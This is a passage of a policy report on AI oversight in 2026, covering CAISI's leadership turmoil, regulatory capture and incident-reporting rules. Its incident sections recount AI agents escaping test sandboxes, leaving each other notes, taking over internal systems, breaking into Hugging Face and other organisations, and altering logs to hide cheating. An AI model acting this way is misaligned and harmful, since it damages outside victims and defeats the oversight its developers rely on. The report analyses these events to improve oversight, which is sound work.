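Government needs people from the companies because few others have worked on frontier models, but these officials may go easy on a former colleague or a future employer. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, found that more American bank regulators left for the industry when enforcement was tougher. This suggests that banks were hiring people who understood complicated rules, rather than rewarding officials for being lenient. The pattern doesn't rule out favours in individual cases, and it may have little bearing on CAISI, whose staff don't enforce anything.

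### How CAISI lost its leaders in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic. The department's account, as reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), is that it selected someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. A department official thanked Burns and said it had decided to move in a different direction.

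The new director was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office during Trump's first term. The Pentagon was then in court with Anthropic over its supply chain designation. That dispute looks like a more likely reason for the change than concern about a director's recent ties to a company he would be testing, although nobody has published proof. Such a concern would be reasonable, but officials didn't cite it in public.

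Fall had little say in the June shutdown, the biggest decision of his tenure. Officials briefed him on the capabilities of Anthropic's models, and his staff seem to have tested them days before the shutdown, but Transformer found that these tests hardly affected the outcome. Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that the president's order on pre-release review, issued ten days before the shutdown, didn't mention CAISI.

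CAISI also had a rival in the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created in 2021. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) describes an office with 85 staff and few powers of its own, whose influence depends on how close its director is to the president. The current director, Sean Cairncross, told senators that he had no technical background in the field. Axios reported in June that he had also clashed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over AI. Both sides had something to gain from some kind of merger, because CAISI had technical experts but little influence, and Cairncross had a White House post but needed experts.

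Members of the president's own party noticed CAISI's decline. In a letter released on 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and to publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

Fall resigned in July after three months (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*). Raman, a mechanical engineer whom the Senate had confirmed in May as head of NIST, became acting director while keeping his NIST post. In August Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Secretary on behalf of the Democratic minority on the House committee that examines competition with China (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He cited reports that the White House had ousted both directors and asked why. Khanna also wrote that Fall had resigned,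 so it is uncertain whether anyone forced him out.

In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story in The Information. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. A senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI.

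By November, CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press, ABC News reported. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it prominence and money.

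The administration's explanation is believable, because CAISI's tests hadn't reached the people who made the June decision. But the White House could have fixed that by inviting CAISI's director to its meetings. Changing whom the staff report to also gives political officials a chance to influence findings before anyone else sees them. Outsiders can't check whether officials have done this while CAISI's reports are on hold.

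### Capture and political control

Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Political control here means that a testing body's findings serve the government of the day. The two can bias findings in opposite directions. An official who hopes for a job at Anthropic may overlook a fault in its models, while one who wants to please a president angry with Anthropic may exaggerate it. Capture and political control can also bias findings in the same direction, if a president wants a favourable finding because he is close to the industry.

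Rules on personal interests mainly help against capture, and would not have protected Burns or given CAISI permission to publish. Governments can make officials sell their shares, bar them from cases involving a former employer and make them wait before joining a company they have supervised. Senior American bank examiners, for example, must generally wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently oversaw.

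Protection against political control requires limits on ministers and presidents. Congress could write CAISI's duties into law, require it to publish its methods and findings after a short security review, and make officials explain in writing why they have withheld a report. It could also give the director a fixed term, but that might offer little protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that Congress could not shield the single director of a consumer finance agency from dismissal by the president. A duty to publish is probably safer, and it also helps prevent capture.

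A body funded by fees from companies is less exposed to budget cuts by politicians, but it may start treating the companies as customers. The US Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the savings banks it oversaw, and some lenders could choose between it and other regulators. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to it in 2007, and Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also gets most of its money from fees, but reactor operators can't choose a different regulator.

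Neither European body's independence has strong legal protection. UK AISI is part of a government department, and ministers changed its name and narrowed its focus in February 2025. It has published awkward findings since then, which is good evidence that it is independent in practice, but a future minister could stop it from publishing them. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the United States. The Office may therefore hesitate for political reasons to fine an American company, even when it has the legal power to do so.

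### What inspectors achieve in banks and nuclear plants

Supervisors spend more time at banks that are already in trouble, so comparing the time they spend at a bank with how risky it is would be misleading. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser avoided this problem in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020).

The Federal Reserve divides the United States into twelve districts. Records of working hours showed that supervisors spent extra time on the largest banks in each district, even after researchers adjusted for size, complexity and risk. A medium-sized bank may be among the five largest in one district, while a very similar bank elsewhere ranks much lower because the other banks in its district are bigger. The researchers matched such banks and compared them.

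The banks that got more attention from supervisors had less risky loans and less volatile results, and they suffered less when the industry did badly. They didn't grow more slowly or earn less, which suggests that close supervision need not hold companies back. But every bank in the study already had a supervisor with legal powers, so the results show the effect of more supervision, not of introducing it where there was none. They also concern ordinary banking risks and may not apply to rare catastrophes.

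Who does the supervising also matters. Some American state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) that federal examiners were nearly twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade the same banks' ratings.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Each site normally has at least two, who can walk around the plant and read its records. They stay at one site for at most seven years, so that they don't become too friendly with the operator.

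Their presence doesn't guarantee that the regulator will act. In late 2001 the Commission's staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year to check for cracks, but the Commission let it run until February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The Commission's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner financial harm. Bank supervisors made a similar mistake with Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023.

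### Could a regulator put inspectors inside AI companies?

A resident inspector who followed a frontier developer's work from week to week would learn more than a team that visits before a release, because internal models keep changing. The inspector could read incident logs, sit in on safety meetings and ask why staff had overruled a warning. Rotating inspectors between companies would make sense, as it does in nuclear power, although developers would worry about inspectors carrying secrets to their rivals.

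Placing two inspectors at each of the five companies that have agreements with CAISI would require ten people, between a third and a half of CAISI's staff. The inspectors would also need colleagues to analyse what they found.

The legal powers would be harder to copy. A bank examiner can start a process that ends in a binding order, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a reactor, but CAISI would need a company's permission even to enter the building. Inspectors at banks and reactors also apply standards that their predecessors developed over decades, while an inspector at an AI developer would often have to decide during the inspection what counts as a violation. The bank study is therefore a reason to try continuous supervision of AI companies, but we can't use it to estimate how much safer they would become.

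### Proposals and their costs

| Proposal | Yearly cost | What it would mainly improve |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million for CAISI | Legal mandate |
| Administration's 2027 budget request | $27–28 million for CAISI | Staff and testing |
| America First Policy Institute plan | $50–100 million for CAISI | Staff, computing power and mandate |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million for CAISI | Money and the licensing of private auditors |
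| National AI laboratory, small version | A few tens of millions | Pay and hiring |
| National AI laboratory, full version | About $130 million, judging by a similar centre | Research and testing on a large scale |

The administration's request to Congress is some evidence that it doesn't simply want CAISI to decline. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026) gives a total of $27 million, while NIST's slides give $28 million, apparently because they also count an inflation adjustment. The request includes 34 new AI positions, which could more than double CAISI's staff if they all went there, and $5 million for work that includes publishing evaluations of frontier models. The White House sent the request in April and told CAISI to stop publishing two months later.

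The AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI less money but write its role into law. House budget rules capped the amount at $20 million, Transformer reports. The bill would also order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department. Some lawmakers have considered the Energy Department instead, because it has supercomputers and national security expertise. The case for leaving Commerce is that its main mission is economic growth, which can conflict with reporting that a valuable product is dangerous. Another department would have a different mission, but CAISI would still answer to the same president.

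To fill staffing gaps faster, the America First Policy Institute suggests exempting up to 20 AI experts per agency from the usual hiring and pay rules. It also wants a reserve of technologists, starting at the Pentagon, who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. The exemptions would help CAISI directly. The reserve might suit a software project, but it would be a poor way to staff a testing body because the testers would still be employed by the developers.

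The most ambitious proposal is a national laboratory. It would be a federally funded research and development centre, sponsored by the Commerce Department and run by an outside organisation. Its staff wouldn't be civil servants, so it could pay more and hire faster. The Federation of American Scientists suggests starting with a prototype of a few dozen people. It compares the full version to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

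That comparison probably understates the cost. The Software Engineering Institute spends about $186,000 per employee on everything, including buildings and equipment. Paying 700 people the median salary of a software engineer at an AI company would cost more than $350 million before the laboratory bought any computing power. A full laboratory would have to employ far fewer than 700 people, rely on lower-paid staff, or get a larger budget.

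The laboratory would be somewhat better protected from politics than CAISI, because the Energy Department would set its goals and let it choose the methods. The White House also couldn't replace its director as easily. But the laboratory would depend on Congress for money every year, and critics have accused the department of micromanaging its laboratories. The proposal would also have the laboratory help promote American AI exports, which would create the same conflict that makes some lawmakers want to move CAISI out of the Commerce Department.

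Recent centres of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up, and developers can release several generations of models in that time. Federal rules also require a sponsoring department to have enough expertise to judge the centre's work, and much of the Commerce Department's expertise on frontier models is in CAISI.

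## How governments learn of incidents inside AI companies

Even a well-staffed agency can't investigate a break-in, or warn anyone about it, until someone reports it. When an AI agent escapes from a test, most of the evidence is in the developer's logs. Only the developer's staff, and sometimes the victim, can report the escape.

No US federal law written for AI requires companies to report incidents to the government. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers share safety test results with the government (Fortune, 2026), but Trump rescinded it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Greg Casar called for "mandatory disclosure of security incidents". California and the European Union already have reporting duties, and the incidents of summer 2026 tested both sets of rules.

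### From the first alert to an official's desk

Before officials hear of an incident, someone at the company has to notice odd behaviour and decide that it matters. Investigators then have to connect it to any harm outside the company, and lawyers have to decide whether a rule requires a report. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how slow this process was in the Hugging Face case.

In mid-May, OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around then an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation and advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use knocked Artifactory offline, responders found that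 the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI fixed what it had found and restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face.

OpenAI still didn't know its agents were linked to the attack on Hugging Face when Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day as an ordinary customer worried about its data. On 20 July, a day after another alert, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response to the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the link on 20 July and the public on 21 July, eight weeks after OpenAI staff had first seen agents on the internet.

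Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A legal deadline for reporting incidents might not have helped much, because such deadlines usually run from the day a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this one without understanding them. Such a deadline may even give companies a reason not to look very hard for incidents.

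Outside reviewers can't determine what OpenAI's managers knew in May. According to Mission Local, the research groups METR and Redwood Research could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated the incident or fixed its causes.

### Who knew, and when

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told a government | When the public learned |
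|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 8–13 July | Early signs in May, link found 20 July | Date not public | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| An OpenAI model escapes its test environment and posts on GitHub | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 20 July |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | No notice mentioned | 30 July |
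| Two more OpenAI models escape tests, one breaking into a website | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 4 August |
| Meta reports that a model hacked a real system | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By late August |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | May | Weeks before the public | Unclear | Early September, from Reuters |

Little is publicly known about what the companies told governments. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about Hugging Face, but it doesn't say when. Neither OpenAI's 21 July announcement (OpenAI, 2026) nor Anthropic's mentions telling a government. The companies may well have told officials privately, but outsiders can't tell whether any government had a chance to warn other possible victims first.

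Anthropic searched for incidents only after OpenAI's became public. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and found three cases by the next day, and the company later reported a fourth. The first three happened in the partner-built tests that were accidentally connected to the internet. In the most serious of these, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it.

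Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything, so the company could probably have kept quiet. That makes its disclosure better evidence of candour than OpenAI's, which came five days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about other cases. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two further escapes on the day the UK AI Security Institute disclosed its own testing accident. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) says that the company withheld news of the German incident. OpenAI calls that incident a "misalignment", meaning that the agents did something it had not intended.

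### What California's law covers

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

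- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
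- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Under the first definition, a developer would not have to report a foreign government's theft of an unreleased model if nobody was hurt.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". According to KQED, this was because nobody died and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion seems to cover only tests designed to provoke a model into deceiving its developer, and OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking. More than two weeks after Snow spoke, OpenAI reported that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their logs to hide cheating, and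 that the first notes in Artifactory came from training runs rather than evaluations. The fourth definition therefore arguably applied, although California would have had to decide what "materially increased" means.

A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue can face this penalty, so each fine is less than 0.2% of their yearly revenue. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

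State officials must review each report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must publish a yearly summary without company names. Members of the public can also file reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, although few outsiders would know that an internal model had escaped.

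### Shorter deadlines in Europe and New York

The EU AI Act requires frontier AI developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
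| SB 53 | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
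| EU Code of Practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The European reporting trigger works much better for escaped agents, because a serious breach must be reported even if nobody is injured. If OpenAI had treated what it discovered on 5 July as such a breach, it would have had to report it by 10 July, the day before its agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. Officials could hardly have stopped the attack in a day, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened and consider whether it was over.

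OpenAI lobbied against California's law in 2025 but now says it should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that a tougher law might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI could plausibly want both stronger oversight and an advantage over competitors, but the law has a gap either way. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that none of the July incidents triggered it. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, his office announced next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California (2026), *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that California's choices also matter outside the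 state. The simplest improvement would be to make any unauthorised entry into an outsider's system reportable, even if it happened during a test.

### Voluntary notice to testing bodies

A developer can also contact CAISI or UK AISI directly, whose staff already know its models. This could be the quickest channel, since nobody has to decide first whether the event fits a legal definition. The clearest promise to do so is Anthropic's June 2026 commitment to tell US officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards. That commitment doesn't clearly cover an agent that escapes from a test with those safeguards switched off. A company that chooses not to report this way breaks no rule.

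### What an employee can report

Whistleblowers matter most when a company knows about an incident and decides to keep it secret. SB 53 bars developers from punishing a "covered employee" who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

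The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

For a California whistleblower law to protect them in warning the state, a member of the OpenAI team that saw agents on the internet in late May would have needed a covered job and reasonable cause to see a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. That would have been hard to conclude from a few stray notes. Another California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking, but it may not have helped if the incident broke no law. The EU AI Office has run an encrypted channel for tips since November 2025, and it can take reports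 from people in any job.

### Is the vulnerability clearinghouse running?

Trump's June order gave officials 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". According to the Federal Register text, the Treasury leads it, working with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, and companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop different groups from scanning the same software, confirm the flaws they find and decide which patches should come first.

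The White House launched Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that it could not order companies to fix anything, and that officials had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. A month later, Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that experts considered the government's promises overblown, though they said the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. There is little public evidence of how much work Gold Eagle does.

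Even a clearinghouse that received many reports would learn about software flaws rather than incidents. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited. Gold Eagle would collect that kind of report, but the report needn't mention that AI agents discovered the flaw while breaking out of a test. Officials could easily close this gap by asking senders how they found the flaw.

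### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports the following year. NASA removes the names before sharing any report. A pilot who files within ten days can generally avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional and involved no crime or accident.

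Protecting people who report incidents can lead to many more reports. When Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity in 2001, its air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Denmark also made reporting compulsory, so the increase was not due to the protections alone.

If a developer could escape penalties by reporting that its agents had broken into another company, it would be less accountable and have less reason to secure its tests, and its victims would be worse off. But punishing companies for what they disclose gives developers a reason not to disclose incidents, such as an old break-in they find in their logs. After OpenAI and Anthropic published their incidents, they faced inquiries from the FTC and the European Commission, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. KQED pointed out in July that silence from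 other developers didn't mean they had had no incidents.

Aviation treats accidents and near misses differently. Operators must report accidents immediately and get no immunity, while people who report near misses get protection. For AI, a government could protect a developer that promptly reports an agent that left its test environment without entering anyone else's system, and offer no protection if the agent broke into another system. It could also punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself. A developer may not know at first whether its agent broke into another system, so protection would have to depend on reporting early and continuing to investigate.

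Confidentiality would be harder to copy from aviation, because only a few companies build frontier models, while thousands of pilots make similar mistakes. If California's first yearly summary describes agents that attacked a company hosting AI models, readers will be able to tell which developer's agents they were.

### Warnings between Washington and Beijing

An AI agent that escapes in California could attack a network in China, where officials might take it for an American military operation. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to want a quick explanation from the other.

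On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The talks left out American controls on chip exports, and Beijing didn't immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes experts who saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite deep mistrust and accusations of AI theft.

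Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping ended their summit in Washington later that week without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). On 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries planned to set up a channel for rapid warnings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

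The nearest precedent is the reporting of nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention requiring states to notify others of accidents that could affect them across borders. But radiation is easy to measure and fairly easy to trace, and an attack by an AI agent may be neither. A government that admits to such an attack also reveals what its developers' models can do. Hotlines between governments are no help if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

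The US government would also have to learn of an incident before it could warn the Chinese government. While OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems in July, the US government had nothing to tell China, because OpenAI didn't yet know they were there.

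## What governments publish about AI risks

When officials learn of a danger, they have to decide whom to tell. They can publish a warning or a test result without a new law, and usually without a company's consent. These publications differ mainly in their intended readers.

| Type | Main readers | Purpose | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alert | People who defend computer networks | Help them stop attacks | Fix weaknesses and look for signs of intrusion |
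| Evaluation of a named model | Officials, researchers and buyers | Measure what the model can do | Usually nothing |
| Scientific assessment | Governments | Summarise the evidence | Nothing specific |
| Warning about a company or product | Customers and investors | Change what they buy, or put pressure on the company | Avoid the product |

### Alerts for people who defend networks

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British organisations protect their networks, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post about attackers who use AI agents. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reported on 24 November that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, and that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers combined software designed for testing a client's defences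 with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC named six of these tools, of which Artex was the most prominent.

The NCSC wrote in the post that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, at least until someone builds a stealthier tool. The agency asked organisations to take basic steps such as finding forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces before an agent does. However, "a marked rise" could mean an increase from five attacks to fifteen or from 500 to 1,500, and the difference matters to a company deciding how much to spend on security.

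A week later, the NCSC sounded more alarmed in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The post followed a UK AISI test in which two models solved the institute's hardest simulated network, where the testers had not planted a flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told IT teams to expose less to the internet and to patch software within hours. The two posts are consistent, because the November post covered tools that criminals already had and the December post covered what the best models could do in a test.

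The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, is more technical. Based on its own investigations and reports it had received, the FBI warned that attackers had used Artex and similar tools since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police. It listed warning signs such as bursts of automated queries, accounts created within seconds, and the word "artex" in file names or in the label a program uses to identify itself. The FBI acknowledged that a careful attacker would change that label.

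The FBI's notice lists 102 internet addresses, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). The FBI told organisations to investigate an address before blocking it, because cloud companies reassign addresses and an innocent business may now be using one.

The FBI's advice on speed is probably more useful than the list. The FBI recommends that software revoke stolen credentials and isolate infected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. But when an AI tool reads emails or invoices from outside, it recommends that a person approve any payment or change to records before it happens, because an attacker can hide instructions in the text.

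Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, points out that the FBI did not identify the targeted agencies or the attackers, and announced no arrests. The FBI named the attack software but not the AI models that ran it, so readers can't tell whether a frontier developer's safeguards failed or the attackers used an open model that nobody controls. The FBI also calls AI "super intelligence", as Trump ordered agencies to do in September, so a hospital manager might read the headline as news of a new kind of machine.

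### Evaluations of named models

CAISI and UK AISI publish evaluations of how capable particular models are. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI ran the model on servers it rented, so it didn't need the developer's cooperation. It tested the model on nine sets of tasks in five fields, including hacking, software engineering and mathematics.

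To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method that psychologists use to score exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of success. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solved half the time.

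CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the best American models, but DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and two of them used tasks that were not public. A developer can choose tests on which its model does well, and buyers can't easily notice this unless someone else publishes results from different tests.

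The gap was smaller for the next Chinese model, GLM-5.2, released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared it to GPT-5.2, from the previous December, in overall capability, and to Claude Opus 4.6, from February, in hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step. CAISI added that anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

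In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to publicly release the model's weights. One test used 41 real flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to use a flaw to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The institutes called the results preliminary, partly because their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 was based only on this test.

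They also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes an expert about 20 hours to attack. The results in the table come from the Kimi K3 assessment and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Release | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
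| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models by July | Various | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 did about as well as the best American model that anyone could buy in February. Testers may have changed their set-up between reports, so a difference of one step means little. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also has no staff watching for intruders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company.

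AISI also published a comparison of open and closed models, using short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty and simulated networks. The gap between the two kinds of model had shrunk during 2026, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. Evaluations like these rarely include advice for readers. An IT manager would learn that a free model can take over a small, weakly defended network, but would need guidance like the NCSC's to act on it.

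### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the conclusions that existing research supports. It includes no new tests and makes no recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026, with advice from people nominated by more than 30 governments and international organisations.

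Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes the competing views and the missing evidence. On jobs, for example, it says that some economists expect new work to make up for the losses, while others think automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. It treats the chance of humans losing control of AI similarly. This approach lets people with very different views sign one document while acknowledging how little anyone knows.

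The drawback is that readers can't tell how many experts hold each view. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, handles this better by attaching numbers to its words, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Such numbers would be harder to justify for AI because there is less data, but even a survey of the contributors would give governments more information than "experts disagree". The AI report's writers do have one advantage over the IPCC, because they keep the final say over their text, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line.

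A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. Since the February edition, Anthropic has announced Mythos, and models have escaped from tests and attacked outsiders. A minister who relied on that edition in December would have missed some of the most important evidence on loss of control.

### Publicity as a punishment

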